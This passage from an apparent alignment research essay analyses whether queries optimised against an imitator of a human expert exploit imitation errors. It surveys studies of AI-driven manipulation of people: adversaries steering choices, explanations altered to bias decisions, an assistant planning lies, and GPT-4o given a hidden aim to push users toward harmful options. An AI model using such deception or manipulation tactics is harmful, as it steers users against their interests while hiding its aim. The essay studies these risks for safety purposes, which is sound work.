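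Erik Jenner's example needs fewer assumptions. Suppose that scores and true values are positively correlated. One could draw a thousand answers and keep the one with the highest score, or alter the distribution until a typical answer scores that high. If the correlation is 0.6, for example, drawing a thousand answers gives a true value about 1.9 standard deviations above average. Altering the distribution gives no improvement if it shifts only the scores.

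Jenner suspected that filtering seems safer than training partly because nobody filters hard enough to match the scores that training reaches. Rohin Shah expected filtering to have worse extremal effects, because it can raise the score only by drawing more and more extreme answers.

The experiments by Gao and colleagues give davidad little support. The relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak, though it moved much further from the original model in KL divergence. But davidad was more concerned about the difference between a rater's quick approval and the judgment of a research group with unlimited time, which these experiments can't measure because they treat the gold model as correct.

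I think davidad's argument is stronger against query search than against reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Rewriting the query doesn't change the model's weights, but it does change the distribution of answers, as in Jenner's second method. A new query can raise the score by getting the model to add a list of possible failures to every plan, and the team's procedure doesn't penalise that change in behaviour.

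### Ability and incentive

Many alignment proposals use a helper model to train or check a main system. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organisation FAR AI, considers separately whether the main system can exploit the helper's weaknesses and whether it has an incentive to. The main system has an incentive if exploiting the helper would improve whatever the training optimises, even if the system has no wish to do so. FAR AI's ratings on both questions are subjective judgements.

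| Proposal | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |

Imitation learning gets a low rating for incentive because its training only rewards matching human examples. That rating no longer applies once the team selects the imitator's answers by score, because selection then favors any imitation error that raises the score. Best-of-N and query search share this incentive but differ in ability, because only best-of-N has a limit on how common it can make a rare failure.

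The last proposal in the table is close to the second idea on Steiner's list, in which an imitator answers hard questions by putting smaller ones to copies of itself. This also involves choosing queries for an imitator, but the imitator needs correct answers from its copies, so it has an incentive to avoid questions that would make them fail. The team's search has no such incentive, because it keeps any query that raises the predicted rating. FAR AI still rates the ability to exploit as high, because a model may have a lot of information about its own weak points. If one of the smaller questions triggers a failure, the bad answer can spread to the answers that depend on it.

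## Do inputs found by searching a model of people also work on people?

After forty rewrites, the team's query gets the imitator to write a highly rated plan, but the expert might not respond to it in the same way. Researchers in psychology, vision and user simulation have run smaller tests of whether inputs found this way also work on people. They train a model of how people respond, search for an input that has a chosen effect on the model, show the input to people, and compare the two effects. An input transfers if it affects people the same way it affects the model.

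If an input transfers fully, the search has found something true about people, which may be a weakness. If it works only on the model, the search has found an imitation error. Many results fall in between, and a simple fraction describes them:

share that transfers = (result with people − baseline) / (result with the model − baseline)

Suppose a query found by search raises the quality of the imitator's plans from 60 to 84 and the quality of the expert's plans from 60 to 66. A quarter of the imitator's 24-point gain transfers to the expert, and the other 18 points are imitation error.

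An input that affects people as much as it affects the model doesn't always exploit a weakness. For example, a search might find a clearer question, which both the expert and the model imitating her would answer better. An input that simply confuses everyone can also look like a successful attack unless people are tested on a control input that is equally strange but not optimised.

### Steering people's choices in simple games

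Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan measured both effects in the same game in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2020). A player chooses between two squares 100 times and earns a cent for each smiley face. Before each choice, a program called the adversary decides whether each square would pay. It tries to make the player choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible. It has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it can't reward the target and never the other square.

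The researchers first trained a small neural network to predict each choice from the player's earlier choices and rewards, using records of 484 people who had played without this adversary. They then froze the network and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning, rewarding the adversary each time the network chose the target. They compared 162 versions of the adversary, each in 2,000 simulated games, and kept the most successful. Finally, 157 new people played against it. During these games the network only tracked what each person had done, so that the adversary could anticipate the next choice.

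The network chose the target 76.4% of the time and people chose it 70% of the time. Equal rewards would suggest 50%, so about three quarters of the effect transferred to people (20 points out of 26.4). The shortfall may be due to imitation error, but Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the people they tested may have differed from those who supplied the training data. Luck in choosing the best adversary probably explains little of the gap, because each version's average came from many games.

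They also ran the procedure on artificial players that followed Q-learning, a simple rule that updates the estimated value of each option after every reward. The adversary reached 73.8% against a network trained on these players and 73.4% against the players themselves, so transfer was almost complete. In this case the behaviour was simple, and the test players followed exactly the same rule as the training players.

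The adversary trained for people achieved only 55.2% against the network that imitated Q-learners, and the one trained for Q-learners achieved 58.1% against the network that imitated people. Each adversary therefore relied mostly on the habits of the opponents it was trained for, and much less on tricks that work on any player.

In simulated games against the human-trained network, the adversary often rewards the target square at the start, until the player settles on it. It then assigns rewards to the other square while the player is ignoring that square, so the player doesn't see them. It also rewards the target only occasionally, which saves rewards for later, and more often for a while if the player strays. Some simulated players tried the other square, got nothing and returned to the target on the next turn. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other square for that turn.

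A second game tested whether an adversary could cause mistakes just by changing the order of events. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary, which had trained against a network that learned from 770 people, chose when the rare symbols appeared without seeing how the person was doing. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but it couldn't put them all there because people would then have needed to stay alert only briefly.

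The third game was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person receives 20 units and may invest some of them. The experimenter triples the investment and gives it to a trustee, who decides how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a network on data from 232 people whose trustee had repaid random amounts. They then trained two programs to play the trustee, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make both players' total earnings equal. Both succeeded with new people, though slightly less well than in simulation. The program trained to maximize its earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The program trained to equalize earnings shows that searching a model of people can also serve purposes those people might welcome.

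The square game allows about 6 × 10^46 reward schedules, so a search can transfer well even when the number of possible inputs is vast. But every schedule consists of events that were common in the network's training data, namely a reward or no reward after a choice. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary could still push the network into sequences unlike its training data, where it would predict poorly. They used small networks to limit this risk (their supplement lists 10, 8 and 3 internal units for the three games). If a search failed on people, they would retrain the network on the new responses and search again. They conjecture that this would often converge, but they did not need to try it.

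### Sales pitches and altered explanations

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised text by training language models to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts for simulated audiences. GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. In the sales task, these characters read two pitches for a product, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the pitches that most of the characters preferred, and also trained it to predict their comments.

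Simulated shoppers preferred the trained model's pitches to the original model's 55.9% of the time. Real people preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The improvement appears to have transferred fully to real people, even though some of the simulated shoppers were film characters.

The 925 comparisons are weaker evidence than 925 independent ones would be, because they came from only 38 people judging 49 pairs of pitches. El and Zou treated every comparison as independent and calculated a z-score of 3.78, where about 2 is the usual threshold for significance. But if one pitch in a pair is clearly better, most people will choose it, so the roughly 19 answers about that pair count for much less than 19 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1 between answers about the same pair, the z-score would fall to about 2.3, and with a correlation of 0.2 to about 1.8. El and Zou also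 tested people on only one combination of task and model, for which the simulated gain was fairly large.

The study is best known for finding that training for an audience's approval can increase dishonesty. Here, a checking model flagged 2.60% of pitches as misrepresentation, up from 2.28%. That increase is too small to explain a 6-point advantage, so people mostly preferred something else about the pitches. The search may have found a weakness for certain kinds of sales talk, or just better writing.

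Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied an effect that is easier to call harmful. Participants judged, with advice from an AI system, whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant will reoffend, among other things. The system showed its recommendation and how much each feature of the case had supposedly counted for or against it. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict people's decisions from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. They trained it on data from 42 to 80 participants per task, and it predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly.

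They then searched for explanations that would bias people's decisions. In the income task, for example, the targets were "above $50,000" for every man and "below" for every woman. The search adjusted the numbers in the explanation until the network gave the target decision a probability of about 90%, or for at most 100 steps. The recommendation stayed the same, and the explanation still had to support it overall.

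New participants who saw these explanations made less fair decisions than those who saw explanations from two standard methods. The difference was significant in three of the four tasks, though on only one of two fairness measures in each, and marginally significant in the fourth, toxic text detection. People rated the manipulated explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones, so they generally didn't notice anything wrong.

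When Li and Yin searched for explanations that would lead people to more accurate decisions, accuracy improved significantly in three tasks but again not in the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. These results show that inputs found on a rather inaccurate model can still influence people. We can't tell from them what share of the effect transferred, because a gap in fairness between groups can't be compared with the network's 90% confidence in each target decision.

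The training data may have helped, because some of the original participants had seen explanations with features randomly hidden or exaggerated. The network had therefore learned how people react to odd explanations before the search began to produce them.

### Does a better imitator make transfer more likely?

Zeng and colleagues, whose customer-service agent adapted too closely to its simulated customer, did not test the agent on people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did test their assistants on people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant by reinforcement learning and varied only the user simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a human user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what real users had written to chatbots. Two judge models scored each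 conversation and supplied the reward.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with help from two assistants. At each turn, they saw both replies, chose the better one and explained why. The table compares the judges' scores in simulation (out of 100) with how often people preferred each trained assistant to the original.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with fine-tuned simulator | Preferred to the original by people |
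|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people showed no detectable preference for the trained assistant over the original. People did prefer the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original, and they preferred it to the other trained assistant 57.3% of the time. A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would have rated the two trained assistants as practically equal.

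Some of the 20 points may be scoring error, because the judges could have overrated the trained assistant's style. But both assistants trained with the same judges, so the difference between them comes from the simulators. Testing with the fine-tuned simulator correctly showed which trained assistant was better, but it overstated the weaker one's improvement. That assistant scored 12 points higher than the original with the simulator and had no detectable gain with people.

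The human test covered only writing. On a separate benchmark of real user requests, the two trained assistants differed most on open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. On the same benchmark, a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant, but a larger role-playing simulator made no significant difference. Suh and colleagues suggest that a more capable language model writes more fluently but not more like a real user.

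In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) compared two models of trust. They had 25 teams of three students play 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, the players divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted, and the team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. The assistant answered correctly 75% of the time for ten rounds. In the other fifteen, it chose when to lie to try to lower the team's score. When it lied, it sided with the player who had been right most often, as long as that player was wrong this time.

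The assistant planned its lies using a model of how trust would change. For 12 teams, the model was a formula from psychology based on counts of right and wrong answers. For the other 13, it was a neural network trained on data from such games, which more accurately predicted how players shared out their points. The neural network attack significantly reduced scores compared with no attack (p < 0.01), but the formula attack did not (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was also significant (p < 0.05).

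This fits the idea that a more accurate model makes a search more effective on people, but the attacks also differed in other ways. The formula-based version planned to the end of the game and had an extra penalty related to its ratio of right to wrong answers, while the other planned five rounds ahead. Musaffar and colleagues also compared the attacks with an assistant that was usually right, rather than one that lied just as often but at random. A team that trusts any lying assistant will lose points, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop in scores came from the planning.

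### Pictures that mislead at a glance

Networks that recognise objects imitate people in a looser sense, because they learn from labels people have given to pictures. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) asked whether adversarial examples for these networks also mislead people who see the pictures only briefly.

The researchers designed the pictures to be more likely to transfer. The search had to find changes that fooled ten networks at once, since a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also added a layer to each network that blurs the picture toward its edges, as the human eye does. The changes were large enough for people to notice, up to 32 brightness levels on a scale of 255. On two networks left out of the search, the pictures succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time.

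Thirty-eight people then saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". Most were less accurate with the altered pictures than with the originals. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture, which disturbs the image equally but hardly affects the networks. For pets, 22 of 35 people did worse with the optimised changes than with the upside-down ones, and the average difference was highly significant, so the optimised changes did more than make the pictures harder to see.

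In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the search had altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of pictures, they picked the label the search had aimed for more than half the time, by a statistically significant margin.

The transfer to people was far from complete. ResNet V2 101, one of the ten attacked networks, classified none of the altered pictures correctly, while people usually did only somewhat worse on them than on the unaltered ones. People might not be fooled at all if they had longer to look, but the evidence is thin, consisting of the researchers' own inspection of the pictures and an email survey in which 13 participants looked at a single picture of a spider.

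In the test with two wrong labels, the bias was significant among people's faster answers but not among their slower ones. The picture disappeared just as quickly whether they answered fast or slowly, so a slow answer may only mean that the picture had left them unsure, not that reflection protected them. Elsayed and colleagues also consider it possible that different adversarial examples would fool people who aren't rushed, which a search on these networks would miss because the networks lack the brain's feedback connections.

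### Noise that a model takes for a picture

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, began with random noise and let the search change all of it, whereas the search for misleading pictures made small changes to a photograph. They recorded a network's response to a photograph at one stage of its processing, then adjusted the noise until it produced nearly the same response at that stage. The result, called a model metamer, is physically different from the photograph but produces nearly the same response from that stage on. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should still be able to tell what the picture shows.

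People mostly couldn't recognise the metamers. When they chose from 16 categories, their accuracy fell to nearly chance for metamers from the last stages of ten standard networks, though the networks still recognised them. Many of these metamers looked like noise. Metamers from networks trained to recognise speech similarly sounded like noise, and people could not make out the word.

Ordinary tests would not have predicted this failure, since three of the networks ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark of how well models predict brain responses. Similarly, an imitator might predict the expert's answers to her students' questions very well and still give a sensible-looking plan in reply to a query she would find meaningless.

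Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from pictures altered to fool it, made the network's metamers more recognisable to people, though still less so than natural pictures. Among networks trained this way, resistance to attacks was not significantly correlated with how recognisable the metamers were (correlation 0.31, p = 0.099). An adversarial change makes a network respond differently to pictures that look the same to people, whereas a metamer makes it respond the same way to pictures that people can easily tell apart.

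Feather and colleagues also found that if other networks could recognise a metamer, people usually could too. This suggests that much of the error is specific to one network. A team could therefore train a second imitator on the same expert and discard queries that work only on the first, much as Suh and colleagues exposed the weaker assistant by testing with another simulator. The check would miss any mistake that both imitators share.

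### Searching for disagreement

A search can also look for inputs on which two models disagree, without knowing which is right. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes this for networks that recognise pictures. The search changes a picture until one network confidently gives it one label and the other gives it another. People can't agree with both networks, so their answers must count against at least one. An ordinary adversarial example doesn't guarantee this, because it may fool both networks in the same way.

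*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) compares language models using pairs of sentences about which two models strongly disagree. Language models assign a probability to any sentence, and these probabilities can predict how natural people find it. The researchers picked pairs from existing text or created them by repeatedly changing natural sentences, then asked people which sentence in each pair was more probable. They found such pairs for every common class of language model, and the pairs revealed differences between models that had seemed to match people equally well.

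In August 2026, Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte reviewed the approach in *Making models disagree to learn how brains compute*. According to the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), the review addresses the problem that very different models can fit the same data about equally well. It connects the search for disagreement between models with Bayesian optimal experimental design, a theory of how to choose the experiment likely to be most informative.

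The method would suit the team because its expert has little time. Suppose that two imitators agree on 99% of her students' questions and that she would side with one of them on the rest. Only about one in a hundred of her answers to ordinary questions would help the team choose between the imitators, but every answer would help if the team first searched for questions on which they disagree. Her answers would only show which imitator is better on those questions, though, and both could still be wrong on many questions on which they agree.

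### Comparing the experiments

The seven studies that optimised an input on a model and then measured its effect on people differ in almost every respect.

| Study | What the search could change | How it searched | How people responded | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues (square game) | The order of rewards | Reinforcement learning, up to 900,000 iterations | Many small choices in a row | About three quarters of the effect |
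| El and Zou | A one-paragraph pitch | One pass of training on preferred pitches | Compared two texts | About the same effect as in simulation |
| Li and Yin | The numbers in an explanation | Up to 100 gradient steps | Judged one case at a time | Less fair decisions in three of four tasks |
| Musaffar and colleagues | When to lie in 15 rounds | Planning ahead | Discussed each round as a team | Significant harm from one of two attacks |
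| Suh and colleagues | Every reply in a conversation | Reinforcement learning until the reward levelled off | Compared replies and gave reasons | No gain or a moderate gain, depending on the simulator |
| Elsayed and colleagues | Each pixel, within limits | Gradient search on ten networks | Saw each picture for about 0.07 seconds | More errors, but far fewer than the networks made |
| Feather and colleagues | The whole picture or sound | Gradient search from noise | Named the object or word | Close to chance for late-stage metamers |

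Inputs transferred in both the square game, which has an enormous number of reward schedules, and the trivia game, which has only 32,768 possible sequences of lies and truths, so the size of the input space doesn't explain the results by itself. It seems to matter more whether the search can leave the kind of input the model learned from. Reward schedules are always made of familiar events, while an image search that starts from noise can end far from any photograph.

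The effect of stronger search is harder to judge, because none of these experiments stopped the search at several points and tested people at each one. As with scoring errors, much depends on how common very large errors are. If real effects on people and imitation errors are independent and both normally distributed, the share of the model's predicted effect that is expected to transfer to people stays the same as the search gets stronger. Under those assumptions, a share of three quarters, as in the square game, would mean that the real effects have about three times the variance of the errors. If the imitation errors are heavy-tailed, the share falls as the search gets stronger. A team that measured transfer after five rounds of rewriting could therefore overestimate transfer after forty.

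Time to think does not distinguish the inputs that worked from those that failed either. The students in the trivia game discussed every question and learned the right answer after each round, but they came to distrust the assistant only after losing points because of it. People who compared sales pitches were in no rush and still preferred the optimised ones. Speed seems essential only for the pictures, and even there the comparison with unhurried viewers is weak.

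Comparisons within a single study are more informative, because fewer other things vary. Simulators trained on real users led to gains that people noticed, the more accurate model of trust led to the more harmful attack, and adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise. All three results suggest that inputs found by a search transfer better when the model is more like people. A better imitator would make the team's searches less likely to end at an imitation error and better at finding any real weaknesses the expert has.

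### The case that nobody here tested

The team is optimising a long, open-ended question against an imitator of one expert, which none of these studies tests. The models in the studies imitate people in general, so individual differences average out. A query optimised on the expert's imitator might depend on a habit that only she has, or on a coincidence in her 20,000 answers. Most participants in the studies also chose among a few options, whereas a plan can go wrong in many ways that a single score would miss.

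The team could run the experiment itself by carrying out 20 separate searches, sending the expert the 20 final queries mixed with 20 plain ones on similar topics, and having reviewers rate her plans without knowing which query produced them. The searches should be separate because 20 wordings from one search could all share the same flaw. Suppose the searches raise the same reviewers' ratings of the imitator's plans by 20 points, and the ratings of her plans have a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between her average ratings for the two sets of queries would then have a standard error of about 4.7 points. That is precise enough to tell full transfer from none, but not to measure closely what share of the improvement transfers.

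This would use up 40 of the expert's plans, but her replies could also reveal reactions that most of the experiments didn't allow. Players in the square game had to choose a square, and people shown an altered aeroplane had to call it a cat or a dog. The expert could reply that the question makes no sense, or ask why anyone would word it that way.

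## Would a real human, consulted the same way, resist better?

Whether the expert would have resisted the team's rewritten questions better than her imitator did depends on what "consulted the same way" means. The team could ask her every version, in which case she would remember the earlier ones. It could ask a different person each version, so that nobody has seen any of the others. In a thought experiment, it could also return the expert to the same mental state before each question, so that each version is the first she has read.

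Like the reset expert, an imitator without memory writes each of its 4,000 plans with no knowledge of the others. People who expect a human to do better are probably picturing the expert who remembers, so part of the advantage they expect comes from her memory rather than her judgement.

### An expert who remembers every question

By the fifth version or so, the expert would notice that the team keeps asking the same thing. She could ask why and who wants to know, check the story with a colleague, say that her answer hasn't changed, or refuse to go on. If a version mentioned pilot results from the spring, she would remember that there were none. She might also work out from the changes that the team likes confident plans, and become more careful about sounding confident.

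But if she is tired of the questions, or the team pays her according to its ratings, she may use that discovery to write whatever gets a high rating. An imitator that never sees more than one round can't learn the team's preferences this way. A person who remembers earlier rounds can therefore add an adversarial Goodhart effect to a search that had none.

A real human's best protection may be that she is slow. At one answer a minute, 100,000 queries would take her 1,667 hours, or about 208 eight-hour days. Research plans take much longer, and if she needed a day for each, the team's 4,000 plans would take 16 years at 250 working days a year.

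A human expert answers slowly, which limits the search but doesn't improve any single answer. Ten decisions to keep or drop a phrase can make an unpredictable failure at most about 1,000 times as likely, while forty can make it up to about 10^12 times as likely. The same limit applies to an imitator if the team consults it equally rarely. Comparing an expert asked ten times with an imitator asked 4,000 times would therefore mostly measure the effect of asking more often. The team would have to run searches of equal length on the expert and the imitator to find out whether her mind makes her more resistant.

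### How well do memory and suspicion work?

People can fail to notice even when their own choice from a few seconds ago has been switched, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had.

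The effect also occurs with moral opinions, not just faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people to rate moral statements on a form that then secretly reversed two of them. When participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view.

An expert who spent a day on a plan would surely remember it better than a face she saw for a few seconds. But she might miss a smaller change. If a rewrite began "as you argued last week" and slightly overstated her argument, she could end up defending the stronger claim.

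In a trial with 233 people, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when the questioner adapts to the person during a conversation. Each participant received three imaginary problems, either about money, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotions, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

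The researchers gave the model one of three sets of instructions. The neutral set told it to help the user. The manipulative set gave it the hidden aim of steering the user towards one particular harmful option. The third set kept that aim and added a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. In all three conditions, the model had the participant's scores on a short personality test.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
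|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Money: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotions: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotions: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotions: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

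The abstract gives different figures for harmful switches in the money problems, 35.8% with the neutral version and 62.3% with the hidden aim. By those figures, the hidden aim adds about 27 percentage points instead of 33, which is still a large effect.

Unlike the reset expert, these participants remembered the whole conversation, could ask the model questions, and had time to think. Most still noticed nothing, and over three quarters of those who talked to a manipulative version described it as helpful. Suspicion also seems to have helped little. In the money problems, about twice as many people suspected the version with tactics as the one without, yet almost the same share switched to a harmful option in both groups. The groups were small (the suspicion rates fit 5 and 11 people out of 38), and nobody asked participants directly about hidden motives, so others may have had doubts that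 they didn't mention.

The choices were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money. Sabour and colleagues didn't test imitators of their participants, so the trial doesn't show whether people resist better than their imitators would. But it is evidence against the idea that people who remember the conversation are hard to influence. Memory can even help the questioner, as in the games where an adversary used what people had learned from earlier rewards to steer their next choice.

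The team's search is easier for an expert to notice than the manipulation in these conversations. A manipulative agent can build trust over one long exchange and hide its aim throughout, whereas the team asks forty versions of one question. An expert who remembers earlier questions is probably better protected against this clumsy kind of search, which works so well on an imitator, than against a patient questioner who never seems to repeat himself.

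### Many people, each asked once

People who each see only one version of a question can't notice the repetition unless they talk to each other. They can still refuse to answer or ask what the question is for. A company runs this kind of search when it shows visitors different versions of a web page and keeps the one that sells the most, and few visitors know it.

Using fresh people also protects the team from one sort of error. If the expert has an odd habit that nobody shares, a search across many people won't find it, because it changes the average answer too little, while a weakness that most people have will still show up in the average.

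The search also gets slower. In the example with 20 yes/no choices, each score had a standard deviation of five points, and the team needed 9,450 answers to settle every choice. If scores also vary between people with a standard deviation of ten points, the variance rises fivefold, from 25 to 125, and the team needs about 47,250 answers, each from a different person. That is feasible for a website but hardly for a question about AI safety research, because there are too few people to ask.

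Surveys give some idea of how people answer questions that assume knowledge they don't have. Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. There was no such act, but about a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did when the interviewer began by asking whether they had one. In 1995, the *Washington Post* asked about the same imaginary act, and 43% of respondents gave an opinion.

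Some of these answers may be reasonable guesses. Someone who distrusts the government could infer that a "Public Affairs Act" gives it more power, and oppose it on that basis. The guess becomes confabulation when the respondent presents it as a view about a law he knows. A language model that invents the pilot results makes a more specific claim, and the expert has a professional reputation to lose, so we can't use the survey rates to estimate how often she would do the same.

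The effect of the opening question matters more for a search than the exact rate. Whether the interviewer invites people to say they have no opinion changes how many opinions she gets, even though nobody has learned anything about the act. A search that rewards definite answers would find this effect quickly, just as it would find "do not ask for clarification" when run on an imitator.

Smaller changes of wording can also shift people's answers. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, varying the verb in the question. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour when the question said the cars "smashed" into each other and 31.8 when it said they "contacted" each other. In a second experiment with 150 students, the researchers asked a week later whether there had been broken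 glass in the film. There had been none, but 16 of the 50 students whose speed question had used "smashed" said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 whose question had used "hit". Psychologists have since found many times that misleading questions can alter what witnesses report.

In the first experiment, a team that wanted a high estimate would only have had to try a handful of verbs. People's answers therefore shift gradually with the wording, which lets a search improve its result step by step, at least for memories and opinions they hold loosely.

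### One person reset before every question

Resetting the expert stops her from noticing repetition and learning from it. Within a single answer, she can still find a question strange, refuse it, ask for clarification or, if the team gives her time and a telephone, check whether its claims are true.

A perfect imitator would do exactly as well or as badly as this person, at least when the only thing that comes back from either is a written answer. Let s be the rule by which the search picks its next query from the record so far. If h(y | x) is again the probability that the expert gives answer y to query x, the probability of a whole search of n steps is

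product over all steps t of s(x_t | earlier record) × h(y_t | x_t)

For the imitator, m takes the place of h in the product. If m equals h for every query, the two products are equal, so the search is as likely to end at each query with the imitator as with the human. No searcher could then do more damage to the imitator than to the human. The argument fails for the expert who remembers, because her answers depend on the earlier record as well as on the current query.

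For each query, an imperfect imitator and the person it imitates may give different probabilities to some sets of answers. Let δ be the largest such difference, averaged over the queries that a search on her would reach. After n answers, the probability of any outcome of the search differs between the two by at most n × δ. With δ = 0.001, this bound is 10 percentage points after 100 answers and 100 points after 1,000, at which point it rules nothing out. The team would also have to measure δ on the queries that a search on her reaches, which may not resemble her students' questions.

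Nobody can reset a person, but some laboratory experiments approximate a reset by making memory useless. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) ran a search directly on human responses. Eight people saw an original picture and an altered one in random order, each for a fifth of a second. One of the two then appeared again, and they had to say which it was. The program made that kind of alteration smaller after a participant gave two correct answers in a row, and larger after one wrong answer.

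The size of the alteration settles where a person has an even chance of giving two correct answers in a row. If p is the chance of one correct answer, then p² = 0.5, so p is about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The program thus keeps the alteration near the limit of what each person can see. A neural network supplied the directions in which to alter the pictures, but people's answers determined how far to alter them. Earlier searches for pictures of this kind ran on a network first, and researchers then had to find out whether people saw what the network did. This search did not rely on a model to predict people's answers.

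Each participant gave 1,350 answers over two days, 25 for each of 54 combinations of alteration and position in the visual field. The program presented the combinations in random order. The researchers used 614 pictures so that nobody could memorise individual ones, evidently because they thought memory could undermine the search. The participants were quick by human standards, giving seven to ten answers a minute, but 100,000 answers would have taken one person 21 to 28 eight-hour days.

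The search worked on all eight people and found similar limits in each. In the conditions Kamao and colleagues report, the standard deviation between people was 10% to 20% of the average limit. For perception at least, a weakness found in one person is likely to exist in others, so asking new people would offer little protection.

These limits are not the kind of failure the team is concerned with, because the program was not rewarded for causing errors and missing a tiny change in a picture does no harm. But the experiment shows that 25 answers can be enough to guide a program towards the point where a person starts making errors, if the difficulty rises gradually and the person can't use what came before.

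Some of a reset person's failures would happen even without the reset. Commenting on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Wei Dai shared a concern of another forum user, shminux, that humans are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so imitations of them would not be safe either. For example, the expert might read in a query that she has an unlimited budget and one hour to prevent a disaster. She has never been in that position and may judge badly, and a faithful imitation would copy her bad judgement.

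The post's writer is more hopeful about the same arrangement. In the discussion, he argues that operators can stay in control of human imitations because they can offer strong incentives, and that imitations would have little reason to rebel if they were reasonably content and had tasks a human could do. He may well be right about rebellion. But someone who controls what an imitation sees and remembers can also keep it from discovering that the disaster is invented, whereas a real person in an office could check by looking out of the window.

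A reset expert can prepare to some extent. She can decide before the first question to refuse anything that seems assembled by trial and error, and she will keep that decision after each reset. An imitator would copy this rule only if its training data included answers she gave after adopting it.

### Could an imitator with a memory do as well?

The simplest way for the team to give the imitator a memory is to paste all the earlier queries and answers into the next query. The imitator could then react to the repetition. The table compares the defences this would give the imitator with those of the three kinds of human.

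| Defence | Expert who remembers | Fresh people | Reset expert | Imitator with a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing repeated rewording | Yes | Only by comparing notes | No | Possibly |
| Refusing, or saying "I don't know" | Yes | Yes | Yes | If its training taught it to |
| Checking who is asking, and why | Yes | Yes | Yes, given time | It can ask but not check |
| Learning over weeks | Yes | No | No | Disputed |
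| Slow and expensive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The first row is marked "possibly" because a record of forty near-identical questions is a strange query. None of the expert's 20,000 answers shows how she reacts to being asked the same thing repeatedly, so the imitator would have to extrapolate. It might correctly predict that she would grow suspicious, or it might infer from forty compliant answers that the author of this conversation always complies.

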